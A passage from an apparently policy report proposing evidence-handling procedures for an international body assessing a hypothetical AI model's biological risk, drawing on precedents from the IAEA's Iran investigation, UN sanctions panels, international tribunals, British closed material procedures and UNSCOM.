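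Iran replied that month with a 117-page assessment. It confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations were real but called the documents forged and the data fabricated, mostly because of flaws in their form and format. Neither point is strong evidence either way, since a competent forger would use real names and a genuine document can lose its original format when copied. The next year, Iran's envoy complained that the United States had never given the agency the originals, according to The Financial Express' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. Without them, it would be hard for Iran to prove forgery or for the agency to rule it out. The agency did question the supplier about its own forensic tests.

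By September 2009 the agency also faced the opposite criticism, with some member states accusing it of hiding evidence against Iran. The IAEA (2009) replied that it had told its Board about all the outside information that it had vetted and that the suppliers had authorised it to share with Iran. It added that it had only limited means of independently checking whether such information was true. The IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009), issued the same month, repeated that the agency had no concrete proof of a weapons programme.

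The IAEA finally published a detailed case in November 2011, in an annex to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). By then more than ten member states had supplied information, including financial records and details of purchases and travel. The agency had added satellite images, published papers and its own interviews, including one with a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. It had also met a foreign explosives expert who, a member state said, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. The agency confirmed in three ways, including by asking him, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds. It judged the information "overall, credible".

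The interviews are the strongest item on this list because the agency conducted them itself. Outsiders could not check how many of the ten governments were repeating each other, since allied intelligence services share reports. Readers also cannot tell which items are weak from a single "overall" grade for a large file.

A year later somebody leaked the Associated Press a diagram that supposedly came from Iranian weapons research. The AP described its sources as officials from a country critical of Iran's programme, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The IAEA's new director, Yukiya Amano, refused to say whether the IAEA had seen the diagram, and physicists soon found a large numerical error in it. A confidentiality system can't stop suppliers from leaking their own material, and a flawed leak casts doubt on all the other evidence in the file.

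### What the agency could confirm by 2015

In February 2012 the agency asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military site where its information indicated that Iran had installed a large chamber in 2000 for explosives tests. Its inspectors entered the building more than three years later, in September 2015. Before then, satellite images appeared to show Iran altering the building, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground around them. The inspectors found no chamber. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but the agency's samples did not support this. Newly obtained satellite images supported the claim that a large cylinder had been at the site in 2000.

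The IAEA concluded in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

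Some of the suppliers' information was corroborated. Iran confirmed much of what the agency had learned about how the organisations were structured, and inspectors visited two workshops that matched their descriptions in the alleged studies. Other parts proved less significant than they had first seemed. The process for making green salt was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme, and several kilograms of apparently missing uranium were within the margin of measurement error. The agency also corrected the site of a large explosives experiment from "the region of" Marivan to a location called "Marivan".

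The agency had received no new information since 2011 on several subjects, including preparations for a nuclear test and the system for setting off a warhead. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* complains that the agency merely repeated its old evidence on most of the twelve issues. The Board adopted a resolution on the assessment in December, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reports, and closed the matter. The matter came up again after Israeli agents took an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 and inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran was still objecting to "unauthentic documents" in 2024.

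The IAEA therefore took ten years to partly answer questions about work that had mostly stopped before its investigation began, whereas a technical body investigating M might have a few weeks.

### UN sanctions panels

The UN Security Council monitors many of its sanctions through small panels of outside experts. The experts travel, interview people and report to a committee of the Council's fifteen members, but they cannot force anyone to answer their questions.

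Under standards that a Security Council working group recommended in 2006, UN sanctions panels prefer authentic documents and their own observations, followed by first-hand witnesses, whose accounts they try to corroborate with other sources. They don't grade sources with letters and numbers as NATO analysts do. The panel on the Democratic Republic of Congo set itself a minimum of three independent and reliable sources when it had neither a document nor its own observation. If naming a source would put someone in danger, a panel typically omits the identifying details and stores the evidence in a secure UN archive.

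The panel on North Korea often attributed satellite photographs and shipping data only to "a Member State", so readers could not tell how many states had supplied them. The technical body could do better by giving each supplying state a number, so that "State 3" always means the same government. However, a reader who saw enough of State 3's reports might guess which government it was.

Panels usually send their allegations to the governments and companies concerned before publication and take account of their replies. (The people on the Council's sanctions lists long had much less opportunity to answer, which is why the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi went to the European courts.)

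Council members have a stronger way to contest a report, because the committee works by consensus and any member can hold up publication. China blocked the North Korea panel's report in 2011, but it leaked. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove findings about Russian violations, and then blocked the altered version. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended its work after almost fifteen years. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN that year. It can publish without Russian or Chinese approval, but both governments can dismiss it as a group of their opponents.

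A halt agreement could avoid the first of these problems by requiring publication after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, with any member's objections attached. Members could still argue over what was safe to print, but they could not block the finding itself. The only similarly easy protection against a state that wants to abolish the body is to give the body a mandate that does not need regular renewal.

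### The trial that stopped

Criminal courts have to be stricter because they can send someone to prison. Article 54(3)(e) of the International Criminal Court's statute lets the prosecutor promise to keep a document secret if it is received in confidence and "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". The provision is meant for leads, such as a UN report that names a village where the prosecutor's investigators could then find their own witnesses. But Article 67 obliges the prosecutor to give the defence anything that tends to show the accused is innocent.

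The two rules conflicted in the court's first trial, that of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader charged with using child soldiers. The prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents that might help the defence, most of them from the UN, and had promised not to disclose them, even to the judges. The judges therefore could not assess how important the documents were. On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to start, they suspended the proceedings indefinitely. They said that the prosecutor had used an exceptional power as a routine way of gathering evidence.

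The appeal judges upheld the stay in October. They held that the prosecutor may accept confidential material only on terms that let the judges see it. The judges must not pass it to the defence without the supplier's consent. If the supplier refuses, the judges must find another way to keep the trial fair. The suppliers then agreed to let the judges read everything, and the trial began in January 2009. The court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

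State B's file on M could cause the same problem. It might contain a tenth message, in which the head of testing admits that the engineer had done the laboratory step before and knew how to fix the mistake. State B has no reason to volunteer that message. If State B showed it to the technical body but forbade its use, the body would know that its own case was weaker than State A had been told.

### Rule 70

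The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia badly needed intelligence. The United States had helped to set up and fund the tribunal, but at first refused to share evidence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The lead prosecutor complained that there might be no indictments without that evidence. Rule 70 of the tribunal's procedure solved part of the problem by protecting those who supplied information at two stages.

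As long as the prosecutor used secret information only as a lead, nobody could make her reveal it or its origin without the supplier's consent. She could use it in court only if the supplier agreed and she showed it to the accused first. The judges could not then order the supplier to produce more or make its witness answer questions the witness considered confidential, but they could exclude the evidence if it would make the trial unfair. When Wesley Clark, the American general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe, testified against Slobodan Milošević in 2003, American officials sat in the courtroom and could ask for cuts before the public saw the recording. Carnegie and Carson credit the tribunal's protections with persuading the United States to share intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Milošević.

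Rule 70 worked best when a confidential lead pointed to something investigators could see for themselves. American aerial photographs showed disturbed earth around Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 men and boys in 1995. Investigators dug there and found bodies. A defendant might object that he could not learn how the photographs had been taken or processed, but investigators no longer needed the photographs to prove that the graves existed.

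The rule is less fair when the secret document is itself the proof. The accused sees only what the supplier chooses to release and has no right to the rest of the file. In M's case, State B could release nine messages and withhold the tenth.

### Withheld documents at the World Court

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can ask a state for a document but cannot force the state to hand it over. If a state withholds evidence it could have produced, the Court can draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against that state. The Court has been very reluctant to do this when a state pleads secrecy.

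In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued at the International Court of Justice, and Albania argued that the ships had been on a hostile mission. The Court asked Britain for the ships' orders, a document known as XCU. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. In its 1949 judgment the Court said it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events showed, and it found that the October passage had been innocent.

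The Court was much more willing to draw inferences about whether Albania knew of the mines. Britain could not prove this directly because Albania controlled the coast, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, and concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A technical body would often be in Britain's position, since State A controls the data centre, the developer and the logs.

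The issue came before the Court again when Bosnia, in its genocide case against Serbia, asked the judges to obtain the full minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council. Serbia had given the minutes to the Yugoslavia tribunal, but Bosnia could see only a redacted version. Bosnia hoped the missing passages would show how far Belgrade had controlled the Bosnian Serb army. The Court declined, saying that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the tribunal. In 2007 it ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it or been complicit in it. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that Serbia's refusal to disclose the full minutes should have affected the burden of proof.

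How much a refusal should count depends on how often an innocent party would refuse. Suppose the engineer's memo has raised belief that M is dangerous to 47%, and State A will not hand over the developer's test logs. State A might refuse 90% of the time if M is dangerous, and 60% of the time if it isn't, because the logs are full of trade secrets. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and belief rises to 57%. If the body instead offers to read the logs on the developer's premises and take no copies, an innocent State A might refuse only 15% of the time. If the refusal rate for a dangerous M is still 90%, the ratio is 6, and a refusal raises belief from 47% to 84%. Britain could fairly say in 1949 that nobody had offered to read its naval orders in private. The body should therefore offer a safe way to share the evidence before it holds a refusal against anyone.

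### Which rules would suit an AI finding

| Body | Who controls release | Can the body check further? | What the accused sees | Lead or proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | The supplier | Yes, by questioning the supplier and asking for access | What the supplier permits | Both, after corroboration |
| UN sanctions panels | The supplier, in practice | Only if governments and witnesses cooperate | The main allegations, usually before publication | Both, with several sources |
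| International Criminal Court | The supplier, but judges must be able to read it | Yes, by looking for new evidence | Helpful material, or something that makes up for its absence | Lead, unless the supplier consents |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | The supplier | Yes, but judges cannot order the supplier to produce more | Everything the prosecutor uses in court | Lead, unless the supplier consents |
| World Court | The state that holds the document | It can ask but not compel | Whatever the other side submits | Proof |

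The technical body can treat intelligence purely as a lead, as in the first stage of Rule 70, because it can run its own trial of M. War crimes prosecutors and sanctions monitors can rarely do this, because they mostly investigate events that nobody can repeat.

State B should keep originator control over its raw reports and the identity of its source, but not over the results of tests that its tip prompted. The body should follow the rule from the Lubanga appeal and refuse any material that the people making the finding may not read. The body also needs the IAEA's freedom to question a supplier of information, which the judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal lacked.

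State A and the developer should hear the allegation in enough detail to answer it, and should get any evidence in the file that weighs against it. If State B will not allow that, the body should drop State B's report from its case and rely on the trial.

The Parchin building shows where this plan could fail. A developer could retrain M or delete its logs far faster than Iran could demolish five buildings, so the body would need the power to order a developer to preserve a sealed copy of a model and its records within hours of a credible tip. An order that named only M would warn State A that someone had disclosed information, so the body should send the same order to several developers at once, including at least one in State B.

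## How can a party contest evidence it is not allowed to see?

M's developer and State A cannot properly answer the case against M unless they know roughly what it is. British courts have the same difficulty when the government relies on secret evidence, and use closed material procedures, in which the judge considers the evidence without one of the parties present. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party, who may get only a summary of it, called a gist.

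### From application to judgment

The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) is the fullest guide to the procedure. In it, Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the procedure's first five years in ordinary civil cases. Suppose that M's developer is British and sues the government over an order to stop training, and that the government wants to defend itself with secret intelligence.

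Before asking the court to allow a closed procedure, a minister must consider the older alternative, public interest immunity, which keeps a secret document out of the case so that neither side can use it. The judge must then be satisfied that the government would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice". Even then the judge may refuse, but Ouseley found no case in which a judge had done so using that discretion. There were 54 applications in the five years, and judges granted most of them. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 more in the year to June 2025.

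The Attorney General, who is also the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. Some terrorism suspects detained after 2001 did not trust advocates appointed this way and refused to take part. Since about 2005 the excluded party has almost always chosen the advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. The advocate represents the developer's interests but does not take instructions from it.

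The advocate and the developer can talk freely until the government serves the closed evidence. After that, the developer can still send her information, but she needs the court's permission to reply with anything more than an acknowledgement, and the government can object to her proposed wording. If there are two advocates, the government may serve the evidence on only one at first, so the other can keep talking to the developer.

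Next, the advocate lists the passages that she thinks should be disclosed to the developer, the government's lawyers respond, and the judge decides whatever they cannot settle. The two sides may agree on a redacted document, a gist, or a question that directs the developer to an issue without revealing why it matters. In one English case about the care of a child, special advocates tested the secret material and the judge estimated that 90% of it then went to the parties, according to *Closed material procedures in English family* (2021).

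If the judge rules that the government may not withhold a passage, the government can still keep the passage secret, but then cannot rely on it. If the passage would have helped the developer, the judge can also make the government drop or concede a point. Ouseley was told of no case in which the government had withheld material after losing such a ruling.

The advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses at the closed hearing and can call her own, though special advocates had called experts only once in the cases Ouseley reviewed. The judge then writes an open judgment for everyone and, if necessary, a closed one for those who saw the evidence. An intelligence agency checks the draft open judgment, and the government has five days to ask for changes. The advocate can argue for moving parts of the closed judgment into the open one.

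### How much must the excluded party be told?

Britain adopted special advocates after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights. The government had wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to India as a threat to national security. An advisory panel considered his case, but he could not bring a lawyer, saw only an outline of the allegations and never learned what the panel had advised. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the court ruled that this was not a proper review of his detention. It pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses on behalf of a person excluded from the hearing. Parliament created special advocates by law in 1997.

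*Chahal* left open how much the excluded person had to know. *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) concerned men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected international terrorists. The court held that an advocate can do little for a client who does not know enough to give useful instructions. A man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates may be able to produce an alibi without seeing the evidence, but a man accused only of belonging to an extremist group can do little more than deny it. The court found that the hearings had been unfair to four of the men. Two of them had seen evidence about money they had moved or raised, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret. Iran had a similar complaint about the IAEA's file, since the documents connecting its three alleged projects were among those it could not see.

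Later in 2009, in *AF (No 3)*, Britain's highest court applied this rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. The suspect had to know enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively, however strong the secret evidence was. The government therefore had to choose between disclosing more and giving up evidence it might need to win. The special advocate Angus McCullough told a parliamentary committee that the government abandoned two of the three control orders in those cases, according to a transcript reproduced in Worthington's *Control Orders*.

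The Supreme Court decided two more cases on the same day in July 2011. In *Al Rawi*, former Guantánamo Bay detainees sought damages, alleging that British agencies had been complicit in their mistreatment. The court held that judges could not introduce a closed procedure into an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013, after ministers argued that they had to settle claims they could not defend without revealing secrets. In *Tariq*, the court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to the minimum gist required by *AF (No 3)*.

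The right to a gist therefore depends on what is at stake. Ouseley found that judges had often refused to apply the *AF (No 3)* minimum when the excluded party had brought the claim. In 2026 the High Court also refused to apply it to the seizure of a solicitor's phone under terrorism law, according to Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police*. A developer suing over a halt would probably have to argue that losing its main business was more like a curfew than a phone seizure, and it might well lose.

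Canada reached a firmer rule through challenges to its security certificates, which let the government detain and deport foreigners. A judge reviewed each certificate using secret evidence that nobody on the foreigner's side had seen. In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck the scheme down because a judge could not make up for the lack of an informed opponent. Parliament then added special advocates. When a judge ordered the government to disclose more to Adil Charkaoui, the government withdrew much of its evidence, and the certificate against him collapsed in 2009. In *Harkat* (2014), the court upheld the new scheme on the condition that the foreigner always gets at least enough information to give the advocates meaningful instructions. It also told judges to be generous in letting advocates speak to the people they represent.

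In *ZZ* (2013), Britain had refused to let a man with French and Algerian nationality return to his family, for security reasons it would not fully explain. The EU's Court of Justice held that a state could keep evidence secret where necessary but had to tell the person affected the essence of the grounds. For M, the ground would be that the model helps beginners make a pathogen, and the evidence would include the volunteers' transcripts. On this approach, the technical body could withhold the transcripts, but it could not merely call M a security risk.

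### The advocates' complaints

Special advocates are among the procedure's best-informed critics. In 2021, 33 of them made a joint submission to Ouseley's review. They needed clearance to publish it, which came six days before the deadline for evidence, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). Parliament had required the review to start as soon as practicable after June 2018, but ministers did not appoint Ouseley until February 2021.

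Ouseley judged that the procedure was generally doing what Parliament had intended, and made 20 recommendations, including an urgent one to give the advocates proper support. One of their difficulties was finding earlier closed judgments. These can contain legal rulings that help an excluded party, but advocates often had to rely on what they or their colleagues remembered.

In April 2024, 25 advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government fixed the defects. Pay rates had not changed since 2001. McCullough, who had already taken this position, complained in *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) that poor support was adding avoidable unfairness to an already unfair system.

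Ministers finally replied six weeks later, in the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024). They agreed to build a searchable database of closed judgments, to let advocates file their own closed arguments, and to add the existing confidential channel between advocates and excluded parties to official guidance. They refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that these talks concern only the open case and do not take place in secure rooms. That is a weak argument for keeping advocates out altogether, because all but one of the damages claims Ouseley reviewed had settled, and only the advocate could tell how strong the secret evidence was. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) described his reaction as "profound disappointment".

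The advocates' independence became an issue again in January 2026. Rachel Toney was acting for a Guantánamo detainee, Abu Faraj al-Libi, who says that British agencies were complicit in his torture. She had been using secret papers from an earlier case effectively. Government staff, including a member of the legal team opposing al-Libi, went to her chambers while she was out, looked through her safe and took papers. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026), Mr Justice Chamberlain found that they had not acted unlawfully and that nobody on the government's side had read the papers, but he called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". He also found no basis for a suggestion by MI5 and MI6 lawyers that Toney's conduct might warrant a complaint to her regulator or vetting officer.

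An advocate also needs a judge who is willing to doubt the government. In November 2026 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed the existence of a secret order that reportedly required Apple to keep its users' data accessible to intelligence agencies. The Home Secretary had argued that even this confirmation would damage national security, but the press had already reported the order, citing government sources, and the head of American intelligence had discussed it on social media. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Secretary had given no details of an inquiry that supposedly found no government leak, and no assessment showing that earlier disclosures in the case had done harm.

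The ruling is encouraging for companies, but the same tribunal had said in 2025 that it must accept a minister's view of the danger unless that view was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. The government might have won if its secret had been less widely known. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order was lawful.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. States had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so. Nobody gave him the evidence or a proper statement of reasons, and only a government could ask the committee to remove him.

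Kadi sued, and in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as far as it applied to him. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's own law, not the Security Council's decision, but in practice a government that froze assets on the UN's instructions had to be able to defend the freeze in court. The judges accepted that officials need not warn someone before first freezing his assets, because he could move his money. But officials had to give him their reasons when they froze the assets or soon afterwards, so that he could respond.

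The EU obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won. In its final judgment, in July 2013, the Court of Justice went through the allegations one at a time. It found one too vague to answer, because Kadi was accused of owning firms in Albania that had passed money to extremists but was not told which firms, which extremists or when. Others were specific enough, but Kadi had offered explanations and the EU had no evidence to rebut them. The court said it was prepared to read secret evidence itself, but would decide the case without it if officials would not produce any.

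The Security Council responded to such challenges by creating an Ombudsperson in December 2009. The first, Kimberly Prost, was a Canadian judge who had served at the Yugoslavia tribunal. A listed person or company can apply directly to the Ombudsperson, who collects information from states, puts the case to the applicant as far as confidentiality allows, and reports to the committee. At first Prost could only set out the arguments. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name from the list has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to reject it or a member refers it to the Security Council. Neither happened in the office's first decade.

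The Ombudsperson cannot force a state to hand over intelligence. More than a dozen governments, most of them European, have agreed on terms for showing it to the office. Others can refuse, but refusing makes it harder to justify keeping someone on the list. By the early 2020s the office had decided about 90 applications and granted roughly 70% of them. Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012 after such a review, nine months before his final victory in court.

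A high success rate suggests that the office takes applicants seriously, and also that the list contained many people who no longer belonged on it and may never have. But applicants never see the full report, and the office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Successive Ombudspersons have also worked on consultants' contracts, which do little to protect their independence when they may have to contradict a permanent member of the Council.

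### Who would argue for State A?

State A would never let State B's Attorney General choose its advocate. It would also distrust a lawyer whose security clearance, and so perhaps career, depended on State B. State B, in turn, would worry that a lawyer from State A might disclose everything in the file to State A's government.

The agreement should therefore create a list of advocates from several countries before any dispute begins. Each party could object to a limited number of names at that stage, and the technical body would arrange the vetting. State A would then choose from the list, as excluded parties do in Britain. State B could object to State A's choice only over a specific conflict of interest, and an official outside both governments would settle the objection within a day. If State B still refused to show the chosen advocate its evidence, the body could not use that evidence.

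The developer should have its own advocate, because its interests may differ from State A's. State A might be willing to blame the company for hiding a test, or might not want the company to reveal what the government knew about the test. The tribunal in the Apple case already handles parties with different levels of access. It held one session in public, another without the campaign groups that had also sued, and a third without either those groups or Apple (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal's own counsel argued for whichever parties were excluded. A hearing on M could likewise have one session that the developer attends but other states' delegates do not, followed by one for advocates only.

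The advocates' papers should stay in a secure room run by staff who work for neither the technical body's investigators nor any government. After what happened to Toney, no one on the other side should have access to an advocate's notes.

A lawyer would also need technical help, which British special advocates have rarely used. A biologist who has done similar laboratory work could question the inference from the harmless organism to the dangerous one, and a statistician could check whether the two groups of volunteers were comparable. Someone who has tested models should examine the model version, prompts and tools used. Many of the best candidates work for frontier developers, so the body would have to look for academics and former employees, and ask whether they own shares in those companies.

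Even good experts may miss something obvious to the developer's engineers. Suppose the evaluators had set M up incorrectly and the search engine group accidentally got more time. The statistician might notice the extra time, but perhaps only an engineer who had worked on M would recognise the wrong setting from an odd phrase in its answers. In a British case, an advocate who wanted to ask about the phrase would have to show the question to the government, which could object. For M, a duty officer at the technical body should rule on such questions within hours, and State B should see a question only if it concerns State B's intelligence.

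### What must the developer be told?

A gist could say, "Reliable information indicates that M poses an unacceptable biological risk." The developer could only deny it. A useful gist has to identify the capability, the version of M and its settings, the test, the comparison and the result. It should also explain any step that rests on judgement and mention evidence that points the other way. With invented details, it might read:

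> We propose to find that M gives people without laboratory training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. We tested the version you gave us on 2 May, with its safeguards off and web search on, and did not train it further. Twenty-seven of 60 untrained volunteers completed the work with M, against 9 of 60 with a search engine. We used a harmless organism. Five specialists think the help would carry over to a dangerous one, though one of them expects a smaller effect. Please send us any evidence that it would not carry over, that our two groups were not comparable, or that another public model helps as much. Please also list every internal test since January in which M helped a member of staff with laboratory work, and say how experienced each person was.

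The last request covers the engineer's test without revealing that she reported it or that State B read the managers' messages. An honest answer would also show whether she had done the laboratory step before. If she had, her evidence could be much weaker. If the developer leaves her test off the list, the body will know that the developer is hiding something.

This gist would probably satisfy the courts in *AF (No 3)* and *Harkat*, because it lets the developer rebut specific claims about a specific trial. It also contains nothing from State B, whose report the body can leave out of its case.

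The transcripts need less protection from the developer than from anyone else, because the developer could get M to produce the same dangerous advice again. A few of the developer's vetted safety staff should be able to read the transcripts in a secure room. Once the body holds a sealed copy of M that the developer cannot retrain, it can show those staff the prompts too, though it would need new prompts for the developer's next model. A developer may need this kind of access to contest the evidence. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to see a demonstration of the jailbreak before it could argue that other public models found the same software flaws as Fable.

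### A hearing in days

Most British closed cases are far too slow for an AI finding. In a Northern Irish case about wrongful arrest, the police applied for a closed procedure in January 2016 and the court gave judgment in April 2025. When LetterOne, an investment company, challenged a government order made under powers to block investments on security grounds, the case took 19 months from the government's application to the judgments. But in February 2022, when the government wanted to stop the BBC from broadcasting a story, the High Court approved a closed procedure and ruled on the secret material within nine days.

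The technical body could match that speed if it already had the advocates, experts and secure room. It could send the gist with the proposed finding and give the developer two days to brief its advocate before she sees the closed evidence. Disclosure and written argument would then take a week, followed by a hearing of perhaps two days. This schedule is tight but feasible, because the argument would cover one trial rather than twenty years of a suspect's life. The developer would need longer to repeat the trial, so it should be able to ask for a review when it has new results.

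If waiting even two weeks seemed too dangerous, the body could order a pause first and hear the developer afterwards, much as the EU may freeze assets before giving its reasons. The pause should end automatically unless the body holds the hearing on time. Otherwise the body would have little reason to hurry, while the developer lost money every day.

A later review could follow the Ombudsperson's method, in which an independent reviewer makes a recommendation that takes effect unless the states reject it. The UN requires the rejection to be unanimous, which would be risky here because State A could block the rejection of a bad recommendation by itself. A mistake about M could also do far more harm than wrongly unfreezing one person's bank account. A large majority of the other states should be enough to reject the recommendation and keep the finding in force, if they publish their reasons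 for disagreeing with the reviewer.

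## Who may see the secret evidence, and who vets them?

A hearing on M would need advocates, biologists, statisticians and model testers who are allowed to read secret files, and the technical body's own staff would have to read the files first. Somebody has to decide whether these people can be trusted. At present only national governments do this, and rival governments don't accept each other's decisions.

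### What a security clearance checks

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), investigators in member countries ask whether the person has spied, supported a group that wants to overthrow a government, or lied on the application form. They also look for weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, such as debts, heavy drinking or relatives it could threaten. For the highest level, the enquiries go back seven to ten years, and the clearance lasts for up to seven years. A person with clearance may still read only what the job requires.

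Most of the information needed to vet someone is in police and security records that a government would never show an international body. The home state can also prosecute a citizen who leaks. Each NATO country therefore investigates its own nationals, and the others accept the result. The UK government similarly offers vetting to British nationals who work directly for international organisations and need to see material classified as confidential or above (*Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information*, 2021). In the EU, the home state investigates and the EU institution then decides whether to grant access.

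These systems depend on members trusting each other's investigators, which is a risk even among allies. Herman Simm, who ran the Estonian office responsible for protecting NATO's secrets, turned out to be a Russian spy, and an Estonian court jailed him in 2009.

NATO countries can give some outsiders access to classified information, but only if they would share similar secrets of their own with the outsider's home country. That would exclude almost all Chinese citizens. China would hold an American clearance against its holder, because it certifies loyalty to the United States. No global body issues a clearance that both countries recognise.

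### The right to refuse an inspector

IAEA staff must keep secrets and take no instructions from governments, but the agency has no police files for checking their backgrounds and cannot imprison anyone who leaks. Instead, the inspected state has a say in who comes. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency proposes inspectors by name, and the state can reject them then or at any later time. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board.

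In September 2023 Iran used this right to remove about a third of the IAEA's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran, including people with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the move but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

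State A could do more damage with fewer refusals, because perhaps only a dozen of the body's experts could judge M's laboratory advice. States should have to object to experts before any case begins, and the agreement should cap refusals within each specialty as well as overall.

### How UNSCOM lost its independence

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows why a state might want to refuse inspectors. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. At first it had no approved budget, so governments lent it almost all its staff and paid their salaries. Many sent their best people, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours.

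Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, so UNSCOM's inspectors had good reason to want help from spies. But the security services that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so anything the inspectors learned about them was valuable to a government that wanted him gone. At UNSCOM's request, the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept these services' coded radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, it gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepted material that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. According to a Boston Globe story reposted by the Global Policy Forum, Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said that UNSCOM had run the eavesdropping until the Americans took it over in April 1998.

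In 1996 American technicians installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They hid antennas in it and listened to Iraqi military commanders, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM did not know, and the intercepted messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had hidden the eavesdropping from the commission, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

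The inspections had already stopped when these stories appeared in early 1999. Iraq had banned them the previous August, and American and British aircraft had bombed the country in December. But the stories made it much harder to restart them. Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for a few hostile governments, and it now had evidence. Butler announced he would not seek another term, and Russia wanted to abolish the commission. UN weapons inspectors did not resume work in Iraq until November 2002.

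### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). Under the organisational plan published the following April (United Nations, 2000), most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Governments could lend experts for free only in special circumstances. UNMOVIC also trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries and bought commercial satellite images, so that it relied less on American images.

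In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said he wanted intelligence to be a "one-way street". Governments could send tips but would get nothing in return, and the supplier would decide whether UNMOVIC could use a tip in an inspection. Blix promised to throw out anyone he found working for another agency. A file the US Department of Defense released describes only two people as receiving the intelligence: the chairman and the officer in charge of it.

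UNMOVIC acknowledged that the one-way rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing information, since a supplier wants to know whether its information was any good. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that refusing to share information with governments would harm inspections. For example, when UNSCOM's inspectors found equipment that could have had a military use, they had routinely asked the country that had supplied the equipment for details. The technical body could allow questions of this sort while refusing to report its results to an intelligence service in exchange for a tip. Even a question reveals something, so a senior official should approve each one.

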